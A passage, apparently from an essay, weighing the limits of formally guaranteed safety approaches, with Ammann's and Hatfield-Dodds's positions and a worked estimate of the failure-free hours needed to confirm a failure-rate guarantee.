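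This suggests that the approach will work best for narrow properties of systems that people have designed or measured well. Ammann accepts roughly this limit, recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. The complaint is fair, though a power grid that is provably harder to attack would be valuable even if chatbots remained unverified.

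Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project. A defender of the approach conceded in the same discussion that there were no compelling ones yet, but pointed out that the paper was less than a year old and that several projects had funding. A good demonstration would state a limit on failures in advance and then count them. If developers guaranteed at most one failure per 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours without a failure to confirm it with 95% confidence. This test is feasible for a fleet of warehouse robots, but nobody can run one for a disaster that must never happen even once. Confidence in that guarantee has to come from evidence for each assumption separately.
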